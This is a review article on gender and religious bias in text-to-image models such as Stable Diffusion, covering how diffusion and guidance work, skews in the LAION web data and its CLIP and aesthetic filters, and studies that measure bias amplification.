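# Gender and Religious Bias in Text-to-Image Models

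## How text-to-image models work and what bias in their images means

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and the image generators of OpenAI and Google are well-known examples, and people use them to illustrate news, textbooks and advertisements. The models learn from pictures and captions that their developers collect from the web, and their images of people reproduce the skews in that material. Gender bias has been studied much more than religious bias, which covers both how a religious group appears and whether it appears at all.

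Neutral prompts, which name a person or role without stating gender or religion, can still produce images skewed toward one gender. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) used six openly available models to make 100 images per model for "a portrait of a surgeon" and another 100 for "a portrait of a nurse", with a few extra words to keep the style photographic. In five of the models, at least 98 of the 100 surgeons were men, but in the sixth, FLUX.1-dev, only 17 were. All 600 nurses were women.

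### From prompt to picture

Most of the models that researchers have examined are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, describe an early one built at OpenAI. Training starts from a real picture with its caption. A program adds random noise to the picture in small steps until only noise is left. The network receives a partly noised picture and the caption, and has to predict the noise. Writing $x_t$ for the picture after $t$ steps, $c$ for the caption, $\epsilon$ for the true noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's prediction, training makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many pictures and noise levels:

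$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

The training objective does not refer to gender, religion or the real make-up of any profession. A network does well on this objective by accurately predicting the noise added to its training pictures. Some newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, use a variant called flow matching, where the network predicts a direction from noise towards a picture rather than the noise. In the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) consider the sources of bias to be the same in both designs.

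To make an image, a text-to-image model first uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text (in practice often one list for each word or piece of a word). GLIDE had its own text encoder, but many later models use one that has already been trained. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that their embeddings get a high score when the picture and caption belong together and a low score when they don't. Dataset builders also use CLIP to filter web data, including the LAION collections behind Stable Diffusion, and auditors use it to classify generated images, so a skew in CLIP can enter at several points. Some recent models add large language models. For example, the HiDream-I1 set-up that Vandewiele and colleagues ran combines two CLIP encoders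 with two language models. Smith and colleagues call the encoder the first entry point for bias, because an embedding of "doctor" that leans male biases the image before the model has removed any noise.

The model also uses a field of random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) write the whole process as $x = G(c, s)$, where $x$ is the image, $c$ is the prompt and $s$ is the seed. If the sampling settings stay fixed, changing the seed produces a different surgeon, and changing one word of the prompt while keeping the seed shows how that word affects the image.

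The network then predicts the noise in the field, a sampling program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, typically 20 to 50 times in the audits discussed here. Large features form first. In the four models that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, the difference in layout between a "man" image and a "woman" image from the same seed reached about 80% of its final size in the first 10 to 20% of steps. In most of the models, the requested gender became recognisable at about the same time. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Smith and colleagues suspect that the compression can lose details of groups that are rare in the training data, such as particular skin tones or cultural objects.

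Guidance is the sampling setting that controls how strongly the process pushes the image towards the prompt. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$), and the sampler combines them:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

The guided prediction is the unconditional prediction plus $w$ times the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. With $w = 1$, the unconditional prediction, which comes from the empty prompt, cancels out and leaves the conditional one. Higher values move the result past the conditional prediction, further from the unconditional one. If the unconditional prediction for a pixel is 0.2 and the conditional one is 0.3, a $w$ of 7.5 gives 0.95. This $w$ is common, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and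 Brown, 2026) used it with 30 steps for all four Stable Diffusion versions it compared. Some models have learned to output the guided prediction in a single pass.

A network can only handle the empty prompt if it has been trained on some empty captions. Nichol and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset or a new objective, and is also one of the main ways to reduce bias. They continued the original training but blanked 20% of the captions. Human judges then found guided images more realistic and closer to their captions than unguided ones, which explains why developers use guidance even though it reduces variety. That loss of variety matters for bias because guidance amplifies the differences between pictures captioned "nurse" and pictures in general. If more of the people in the nurse pictures are women, guidance amplifies that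 too. Nichol and colleagues observed stronger biases when they used guidance.

### What a neutral prompt leaves open

In English, a writer can mention a boss or a nurse without giving a gender, but a photographic portrait leaves much less unspecified because it needs a face, hair, clothes and some kind of background. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) analyse this mismatch in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. Any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture has to contain. Some omitted details are too ordinary to mention, such as the fact that people wear clothes, and others depend on where the writer lives, such as what a wedding or a place of worship looks like. They argue that when the prompt doesn't specify a detail, a model is likely to rely on correlations in its training data. For example, given the prompt "a boss addressing workers",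 it may well depict the boss as a man.

Similar bias occurs with religion, even when a model is trained without pictures of people. Nichol and colleagues released a small version of GLIDE trained this way, and it still often reproduced Western stereotypes when prompted for "a religious place".

Replacing a word or phrase in a prompt with a near-synonym can sharply change the proportion of men and women in the images. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two commercial generators four phrases that most speakers would treat as interchangeable, 400 times each. In OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, "a human being" produced 99.2% men, while "someone" produced 27.5% men. In Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, "a person" produced 99.0% women. The default gender therefore depends on both the model and the wording, and English usage alone cannot explain it. It is also hard to tell which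 part of a commercial product is responsible, because its developer may add hidden text to the prompt.

Hutchinson and colleagues see two ways to avoid settling a detail that the prompt leaves open. A system can keep the detail ambiguous in the picture, for example with a stick figure or a person facing away, or it can return a set of images that covers the possible readings. A single photorealistic portrait has to show one reading, so one image of a male surgeon is not evidence of bias. Skew can only be seen across many images generated from different seeds.

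### Kinds of bias

Smith and colleagues sort the findings of this literature into six types. Stereotyping and composition can be combined because both concern how people appear, leaving five types.

| Kind of bias | Name in the survey | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal representation | Representation | Some groups appear more often than others | A neutral job prompt yields mostly men |
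| Stereotyped depiction | Stereotyping; composition | Unrequested roles, traits, clothes or settings go with a group | "Boy feeding woman" comes out as a woman feeding a boy |
| Amplification | Amplification | Output is further from balance than the training data | About 10% women among generated engineers, against 25% in the training data |
| Unequal quality | Fidelity | Errors or poor matches to the prompt are more common for some groups | A white torso with Black limbs |
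| Unequal filtering | Censorship | Safety filters block or alter some identities more than others | A refusal to depict "a person with bipolar disorder" |

Stereotyped depiction needs its own definition because a headcount can miss it completely. Someone who asks for "a woman firefighter" will nearly always get a woman, and there is nothing left to count. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore compare pairs of images that share a seed and an occupation and differ only in the word "man" or "woman". Let $\phi(x)$ list the visible facts that the request leaves open, such as pose, gaze, held objects and clothing. The depiction bias for occupation $p$ is the average difference within pairs:

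$$\beta_p = \mathbb{E}_s[\phi(x^{\text{woman}}_{p,s}) - \phi(x^{\text{man}}_{p,s})]$$

$\phi$ excludes hair length, facial hair and make-up because they are how the image shows the gender the user asked for. The images typically show men doing the work and women posing for the camera. The researchers also calculate the difference for prompts that name no job and subtract it, to separate the occupation's effect from how the model depicts women in general.

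"Amplification" has more than one meaning in this field. In the table, it compares a model's output with its training data. Gupta and Brown calculate an "amplification gap" by comparing output with US workforce figures instead. A model can match the shares in its training data exactly and still be far from the workforce figures if the web pictures it was trained on were already far from them. The reference distribution is the set of shares against which a researcher compares output, and a figure for bias means little unless the reader knows which reference it uses.

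### A measured skew and a judgement of unfairness

Smith and colleagues use "bias" only for the measurement and "fairness" for comparing that measurement with an ideal, which has to be justified. Many papers don't clearly distinguish the two. The usual ideals are equal shares of the images for each group, shares that match the real world, and equal image quality for every group.

The same images can look more or less biased depending on whether we compare them with the workforce or with an even split. In the workforce statistics that Gupta and Brown use, 22% of US surgeons are women. A model that produced 22 women in 100 surgeons would match the workforce but fall 28 points short of an even split. In the same statistics, 87% of nurses are women, so a model that produced only women would be 13 points above the workforce share and 50 points above an even split. We can't determine which standard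 is right by measuring more. Smith and colleagues complain, with good reason, that authors rarely explain why they chose their standard.

They also distinguish naming a target from setting a pass mark, such as "within five points of the workforce share". Few studies set a pass mark, and checking one takes more data than most audits provide. Gupta and Brown made 100 images for each job and model, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 9.8 points when the true split is even. Checking a five-point tolerance would take nearly 400 images.

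### Perceived gender and religious markers

Because the people in generated images do not exist, they have no inherent gender or ethnicity and belong to no social group, as Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stable Bias*. Researchers can therefore record only their perceived gender, the gender that a viewer or a classifier reads from the picture. Vandewiele and colleagues labelled 15,000 images by eye and reported no androgynous figures. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program trained mainly on real photographs. One of them checked 50 images by hand and agreed with the program on 48.

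These labels are nearly always "man" or "woman". *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found only six that looked beyond these two. Counting images with these two labels can show how often a model produces conventional-looking men and women, but it leaves out non-binary people even if the model depicts them.

Religion is harder still to identify, because a face alone doesn't show it. A viewer has to rely on a religious marker, a visible sign such as a headscarf, turban, cross or place of worship. Gizmodo reported an early case in which Stable Diffusion responded to the prompt "modest designer" with several people who seemed to be wearing hijabs. A headscarf doesn't establish that a woman is Muslim, since women of several faiths and of none cover their hair. Most religious people wear nothing that would identify them in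 a portrait, so viewers can't infer religion from an image without a marker, and no one can measure the share of Christians or Hindus among a model's "doctors". Researchers can measure how often markers appear without being requested and how a model depicts people when the prompt names their religion. Because a headscarf usually signals a woman and a turban usually a man, a count of markers can miss half of a community.

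This difficulty probably partly explains why the evidence is so lopsided. Of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 32 studied gender. Six studied what they call geo-cultural bias, and religion had no category of its own.

### The harms that critics allege

Most of the alleged harms are representational, meaning they concern how a group is portrayed rather than who gets a job or a loan. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, interviewed people about Stable Diffusion's images of faces and documented complaints of stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation and erasure. Women, for instance, saw mostly men in images of a "person" from some country. Most participants were women, as the researchers acknowledge, so the interviews show that people feel these harms but provide little evidence of how common they are.

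In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki argue that pictures of male managers and female secretaries may make that division of jobs look normal to the many people who use the models. They also object to images in which everyone of a given race looks alike, which they connect with Orientalism, the criticism that Western depictions reduce the Middle East to a few stock types. Wan and colleagues warn of a more direct danger, that if police used such a model to sketch a suspect, the face it produces by default could help convict the wrong person.

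## What the image and caption data taken from the web contains

Most of what researchers know about the training data of text-to-image models comes from LAION, a non-profit founded in 2021 to make open counterparts to the private datasets of companies such as OpenAI. Its first large collection, LAION-400M, covers about 414 million web pictures with captions. LAION-5B covers 5.85 billion, and Stability AI trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Both collections consist of links and captions, so anyone who trains on them has to download the pictures from the original sites.

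### From web pages to training pairs

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started building the larger collection, *LAION-5B*, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates back to 2008. A recent snapshot held about 3 billion pages. Using this archive brings in almost anything on the open web, including shops, personal blogs, pornography and hate sites, and gives the most weight to whoever publishes most.

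A program then searched the pages for images with alt-text, a short text that site owners can attach to an image. Screen readers read it aloud to people who can't see the picture, and search engines use it for indexing. The program discarded images without alt-text, which excludes much of what people post. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites a study of 9.2 million tweets in which only 0.1% had alt-text. Shops and photo agencies have a commercial reason to write it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 web domains supplied about 36% of the pictures in a subset of 1.2 billion LAION-5B images. Most of the 25 were online shops, stock-photo sellers and web hosts.

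After removing very short captions, tiny files and duplicates, the makers filtered the rest with CLIP. A program computed CLIP's embedding $u$ of each picture and $v$ of its caption, and took their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The filter is meant to remove captions unrelated to the image, but it relies entirely on associations CLIP has already learned. It can reject an accurate caption if CLIP's training data contained few like it, and keep an insulting one if it fits a stereotype. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that their data inherits CLIP's biases and advise against using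 it in products without careful study.

A language-detection program sorted the captions before the makers downloaded the pictures. Of the captions that passed the CLIP filter, about 2.32 billion are in English and 2.26 billion are in more than 100 other languages. Another 1.27 billion, often names of products and places, are too short or garbled to assign to a language. Stable Diffusion's developers used the English part, so the model's training pictures of mosques in Indonesia or Hindu weddings in Gujarat were mainly ones with English captions.

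### Why alt-text describes people badly

Alt-text rarely reads like a description. Many site owners write it for search engines, so it may be a string of keywords, a product name or a file name. When Schuhmann and colleagues searched their own collection for "pink photo of Tokyo", the first result had the caption "pink, japan, aesthetic image".

For pictures of people, the omissions in captions matter more than the errors. Caption writers tend to mention what seems notable. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this is why few captions identify anyone as white, and it is probably also why most don't mention people's religion. Captions also describe the whole image, so if a news photo shows a defendant, a lawyer and two police officers, training links the word "murderer" in the caption equally to all four. People who illustrate pages about nursing choose which nurses to show, so the model learns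 the word "nurse" from those choices rather than from a representative sample of nurses.

### What the filters keep

LAION released only the pairs that passed its CLIP filter, so its data can't show what the filter removed. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of CLIP filtering on CommonPool, a similar web collection that its makers published unfiltered. They took 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity. They then ran Amazon's face-analysis program on a sample of 100,000 images, about 11,000 of which contained exactly one face. Men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, because the pass rate for pictures of men was 3.8 percentage points higher.

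Among children and teenagers, girls were more common than boys and passed more often, but above the age of 20 the pattern reversed, and older women did especially badly. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* reports an analysis of 1.4 million web images in which women appeared younger than men across occupations.

Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the CLIP filter less often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, and the web domains with the lowest pass rates mostly belonged to non-Western countries. Hong and colleagues caution that CLIP may not be the only cause, since some sites may write better alt-text, but a model trained on the filtered data gets the same skew either way.

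Stable Diffusion's developers also selected pictures for their looks. Schuhmann had trained a small model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, to estimate from a picture's CLIP embedding how people would rate it out of 10. Taylor and colleagues traced the training ratings mainly to photographers on an English-language competition site and to Western AI enthusiasts. They then tested which captions were unusually common among pictures that scored at least 6.5, a popular cut-off for fine-tuning. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for a word $t$ is:

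$$\mathrm{PMI}(t) = \log \frac{P(t, \text{high score})}{P(t)\,P(\text{high score})}$$

PMI is zero if the word and a high score are unrelated, positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative if less often. "Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity terms, while words for men and for LGBTQ+ people had negative PMI. The aesthetic filter therefore favoured captions that name women, whereas the CLIP filter removed more women's faces. Taylor and colleagues interpret the aesthetic filter's result as a male gaze, a taste for women as something to look at. That is plausible, but word counts can't show what the women in those pictures look like.

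### Pornographic and hateful captions

Birhane and colleagues published the first audit of LAION-400M within weeks of its release in 2021. On the dataset's search page, searches for harmless words such as "aunty" and "Nigerian" returned pornography. The search software could have caused this, so they also searched the captions directly for three words and counted how many matching entries had a sexual term in the caption or web address.

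| Search word | Matching captions | Share with a listed sexual term |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

These percentages may be too high, because the list of sexual terms included "hot", which a plain string match would also find in "photo" and "hotel". There is also no figure for captions in general, or for "monk" or "priest", to compare them with. Of the 2,761 flagged "nun" entries, LAION's own automatic label marked only 273 as unsafe and 1,623 as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as evidence that the label was unreliable, but some of the disagreement may come from their word list. The searches still show that the dataset contained a lot of pornography paired with everyday words for women.

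Two years later, in *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a larger dataset is cleaner. They ran 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B through a hate speech detector, which estimates the probability that a caption is hateful, targeted at particular people, or aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5. The failure rate rose from 0.298% in LAION-400M to 0.344% in the English part of LAION-5B, or roughly 8 million captions in the latter. That is an increase of about 15%, or 12% on the most cautious reading of the margins of error.

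The difference is small but statistically significant, though it is less clear that dataset size caused it. LAION-400M used a stricter CLIP cut-off of 0.30, and Birhane and colleagues themselves suggest the change to 0.28 as one explanation. Another possibility is that the larger dataset drew on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl. Birhane and colleagues also found violently misogynistic captions attached to inoffensive pictures, which an image-only filter will miss.

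### The people in LAION-400M

Caption searches find only people whom the caption mentions. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) recovered about 90% of the dataset's images and searched those instead. An object-detection program drew a box around every person it found. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels on a side, in which gender is too hard to make out, leaving about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

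To label that many, they used three multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, to classify perceived gender in 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They then trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used it to label the full set. It matched the agreed labels 97.2% of the time on boxes held back for testing. They trained a second classifier in the same way for seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity, and it was 87.4% accurate. On a sample of 648 images, two human annotators agreed with each other barely more than they did with the classifiers, so the labels are about as reliable as a person's guess, which is not very reliable for ethnicity.

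About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. In more than half the boxes, the person's ethnicity is unclear.

Girrbach and colleagues then collected the images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "arrest". Men's share of these images was 57% higher than their share of the whole dataset. The differences by ethnicity were larger.

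| Perceived group | Change in share among crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People perceived as Middle Eastern appear beside crime words about three times as often as expected from their numbers. Their captions were also the most negative: 40% had negative wording, according to a program that scores text by its emotional vocabulary, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women. The crime-related captions may refer to victims, lawyers or police rather than suspects, and the list of crime words includes some with innocent meanings, such as "battery" and "conviction". This weakens any claim about how the captions portray individuals, but it matters less for training, because a model learns from images and words that appear together, whatever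 the reason.

### Web pictures compared with text and the workforce

A dataset could contain more men than women simply because of who does which jobs. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested this on web images in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They took 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "physicist" and "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English, and downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each in August 2020. Three human coders judged the gender of each face. The researchers scored every word from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

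For text, they used word embeddings computed from a large collection of news articles, measured whether each word lay closer to words such as "she" and "woman" or to words such as "he" and "man", and rescaled the result to the same range. Over the 2,986 words with both measures, the average was 0.03 in text and 0.14 in images. Gender associations were stronger in images than in text for both female-leaning and male-leaning words.

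The gender lean of a word embedding and the share of faces that are male are different kinds of quantity, so putting them on one scale is debatable, although the result held under other methods of rescaling. The comparison with the workforce is simpler. Across 685 occupations with matching US statistics for 2019, the average score was 0.08 in the workforce (54% men) and 0.15 in the images (57.5% men), with each occupation counted equally. Web images therefore exaggerate the male majority even before they are collected into a dataset or used to train a model.

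The exaggeration also affects people. Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans use Google to look up occupations, some through pictures and some through news text. Afterwards, those who had searched for pictures gave more gendered ratings of the occupations. On the same scale, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after picture searches.

### How much of the skew models inherit

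Girrbach and colleagues used the same list of words and a second list to test how closely models follow the data. For each word, they found the LAION-400M captions that contain it, kept those whose picture shows only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generate pictures of each kind of person, aiming for 100 usable images per word, and calculated the share of women in those. They fitted a straight line to predict the share of women in the generated pictures from the share in the LAION-400M pictures.

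The line explained 64% of the variation between words in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the researchers measured bias as the difference between a word's similarity to pictures of women and its similarity to pictures of men. The line explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in these models, depending on which pictures they used. The researchers summarize these results by saying that 60 to 70% of the gender bias in the models is linearly predictable from the data.

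The 60 to 70% figure is $R^2$, which measures how well the points fit a line regardless of its slope, so it doesn't show how much of the bias the data causes. If a model doubled every skew in its data, $R^2$ would be 1, even though half of the final skew would come from the model. Measuring amplification requires comparing the gender shares in the data directly with those in the generated images. Some of the unexplained variation may still come from the data indirectly, for example when a word often appears near another word that is itself gendered. The match between data and model is also approximate, because Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B rather than LAION-400M. Even so, a correlation of 0.80 across more than two thousand words is strong evidence that the captions and pictures largely determine which words a model associates with men or women. The same test for ethnicity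 was inconclusive, because too few of the words occurred with people who weren't white.

### What is known about religion

No comparable work exists for religion. The evidence consists of a few results from audits that mainly studied other topics, and "nun" is the only religious word in the 2021 counts.

Taylor and colleagues found that captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more common than expected by chance among the highest-scoring pictures, while those mentioning Jews or Muslims were less common. They also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. None of the 13,054 images from the Islamic art department scored 6.5 or more, but neither did any of the 6,887 from the medieval department, which has a lot of Christian art. The predictor gives higher scores to realistic paintings, prints and photographs than to objects, which could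 explain both results.

Hong and colleagues searched for words for Christians, Jews and Muslims, but not for Hindus, Sikhs or Buddhists. Captions that combined words for Asian people and Christians passed the CLIP filter relatively rarely, while those that combined words for Europeans and Christians passed relatively often. This fits the filter's general tendency to favor Western material, though some of the combinations they studied may appear in only a few captions.

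Girrbach and colleagues had a model write a description of every person in LAION-400M, sorted the descriptions into topics and calculated which topics were most typical of each group of people. For men perceived as Middle Eastern, "Islam" came first and "firearms & weapons" second, followed closely by several military topics. For Middle Eastern women, the leading topics were Islam, freedom of religion and religious discrimination. Hinduism and Sikhism ranked high for South Asians and Buddhism for Southeast Asian men, while no religion was among the top 20 topics for white men or women. The data seems to associate religion with foreign-looking people, and Islam in particular with armed conflict.

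The results call for caution because the language model that wrote the descriptions may have added its own stereotypes. The analysis also doesn't show that Islam and weapons occur in the same pictures. It sorts people by apparent ethnicity, not religion, and most Muslims live outside the Middle East.

Nobody appears to have counted the headscarves, turbans, crosses or places of worship in LAION's images, or measured how much of its hateful text targets religious groups. The program used to produce the 2023 hate-speech figures was trained to detect misogyny and racism, with no separate category for religion. The test that linked gender in the data to gender in the models also has no equivalent for religion.

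### Models with undisclosed data

Developers of newer models reveal much less. Stability AI says only that it trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, on a wide variety of data, including "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues suspect that the scrutiny of LAION has made companies cautious. Artists and photo agencies have sued over copyright, and LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher identified child sexual abuse images in it. OpenAI and Google also do not disclose the training data of their current commercial generators, so any conclusions about those generators based on LAION are inferences.

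The inference has some support, because these models also need enormous numbers of captioned pictures, and Guilbeault and colleagues found the same gender skew on Wikipedia and the film database IMDb as on Google Images, so it isn't unique to LAION. But a company can license pictures, filter them, generate new ones or rewrite the captions, and each of these changes what the model learns. In Balestri's test, Google's generator nearly always drew a woman for "a person", which is hardly what we would expect from a model trained on web data with more men than women.

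## How training and sampling turn skewed data into skewed images

A diffusion model that fits its training data well should reproduce the proportions in that data. A very noisy picture could have come from many different originals, so the guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average of them, weighted by how common each one is among training pictures with that caption. If 25% of the pictures captioned "engineer" show women, those pictures supply a quarter of the weight at the start of sampling. A sampler that followed such guesses exactly, in very small steps, would produce a woman from about 25% of seeds.

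Real networks come close to this when they work without captions or guidance. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained diffusion models of this kind on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity faces. They generated 10,000 faces and used the same classifier to label these and real faces held out of training. For clear-cut attributes, such as being male or wearing glasses, the share changed by only 0.71 percentage points on average. For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as smiling or looking young, it changed by at least 3.25 points. Many faces are close to the line between "smiling" and "not smiling", so a slight difference in the images can change many labels.

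Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, but also gave the model a label. Handwritten digits stood in for occupations, and the colours red and green for gender. The share of red in the training data ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without guidance, the shares in the model's output stayed within about 2 percentage points of those in the training data.

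Stable Diffusion's output often looks more skewed than its training data, partly because researchers compared it with the wrong training images and partly because of what happens during sampling.

### The bias amplification paradox

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with the LAION pictures used to train them. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four neutral prompts, including "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]" and "A photo of a/an [occupation] at work", for a total of 124,000 images per model. They also randomly sampled 500 training pictures per occupation from those with captions that mentioned it. They kept pictures with a single detectable face, used CLIP to classify perceived gender, and dropped any picture where CLIP's probability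 was below 90%.

Their measure of amplification for an occupation and prompt is:

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

$G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ is the percentage in the training images. Each term is a distance from an even split, so $A$ is positive when the output is further from balance than the data. Seshadri and colleagues averaged $A$ over occupations and prompts but excluded occupations whose majority gender changed. For example, they would exclude an occupation that was 45% women in the training images and 80% in the generated images, even though its distance from an even split grew from 5 points to 30.

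On this measure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify bias by 12.57 points on average. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones:

$$A = |10 - 50| - |25 - 50| = 40 - 25 = 15$$

Smith and colleagues use these two numbers as their example of amplification. However, Seshadri and colleagues also split the engineer captions by whether they stated the person's gender. Women made up 40% of the engineers where the caption stated gender and 10% where it didn't. The prompts don't state gender either, so the captions that leave it out are the better comparison. Using them gives $T = 10$ and an amplification of zero.

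The two groups differ so much because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Of the training pictures that show female mechanics, 68% have captions that state the gender, compared with 30% of those that show male mechanics. Suppose a dataset has 20 pictures of female mechanics and 80 of male ones. At those rates, removing the pictures whose captions state gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, and the share of women falls from 20% to about 10%. A model trained on all 100 pictures would learn to associate "female mechanic" with women and "mechanic" alone with a group that is about 90% men, and a neutral prompt would use the second association.

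Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. In LAION captions, "president" can mean the head of a business association or a basketball team's president of operations, while Stable Diffusion mostly generates national leaders for the prompt "a photo of the face of a president". Many captions also describe clothes, activities or places that hint at gender. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions for each occupation that most resembled the prompt. They measured resemblance with Sentence-BERT, a separate text model, because CLIP's text encoder is part of Stable Diffusion.

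| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Only those that don't state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar, and don't state gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4 disappears when the captions resemble the prompts. Seshadri and colleagues then used the original training captions as prompts, generating ten images for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points overall and 2.05 points for captions that don't state gender. When a caption did state gender, the generated person's gender matched it in 98.41% of cases.

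The remaining 4.35 points are harder to explain, and they vary a lot with the prompt's wording. The remainder is 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". The wording can also reverse the majority. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Seshadri and colleagues suspect subtler differences between captions and prompts. They could not isolate the effect of CLIP's text encoder because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data.

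The correction may also be too large, because Sentence-BERT has biases of its own, as the researchers acknowledge. If it selects captions whose pictures are more stereotyped, $T$ moves towards $G$ and the measured amplification falls even though the model hasn't changed. The split by stated gender doesn't have this problem, and it alone removes almost a third of the amplification.

This affects what a developer should fix, though it doesn't help someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. Counts of how often women appear with a given word in LAION can overstate how many women a neutral prompt will produce, because many of the captions specify that the person is a woman. Adding more pictures captioned "female engineer" might therefore do little for the prompt "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to be more like the prompts people use.

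### Following the skew from text to image

A second line of research looks at where the skew appears inside the model. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) uses prompts in sets of three that differ only in a word such as "person", "woman" or "man". Most of the prompts came from captions in four public datasets, and ChatGPT generated others about professions. All three prompts in a set used the same seed. The researchers made about 234,000 images with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion.

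They then tested whether the neutral version was more similar to the feminine or the masculine one at three stages: the text embedding, the compressed image after the last denoising step, and the finished picture. They used cosine similarity for the first two stages and several measures for the finished pictures, including the cosine similarity between embeddings from DINO, an image-recognition network. The table gives the results for prompts from one of the caption datasets.

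| Stage | Version 1.4: neutral and feminine | Version 1.4: neutral and masculine | Version 2.1: neutral and feminine | Version 2.1: neutral and masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Compressed image | 0.770 | 0.798 | 0.755 | 0.782 |
| Finished picture (DINO) | 0.543 | 0.576 | 0.527 | 0.566 |

The neutral version was closer to the masculine one at every stage, in every prompt set and in all three models. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias starts in the text embedding and continues through the rest of the process.

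The numbers support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. In version 2.1, which has a different text encoder, the gap between the two text similarities is only 0.002, compared with 0.022 in version 1.4. Yet the gaps in the finished pictures are 0.039 and 0.033, respectively. The denoising network may respond strongly to small differences in the embedding, or it may have learned a bias of its own. Comparing the stages can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody changed one stage while holding the others fixed. The similarities also don't measure how many men and women the model draws, since a "person" picture can resemble the "man" picture because the two have the same layout.

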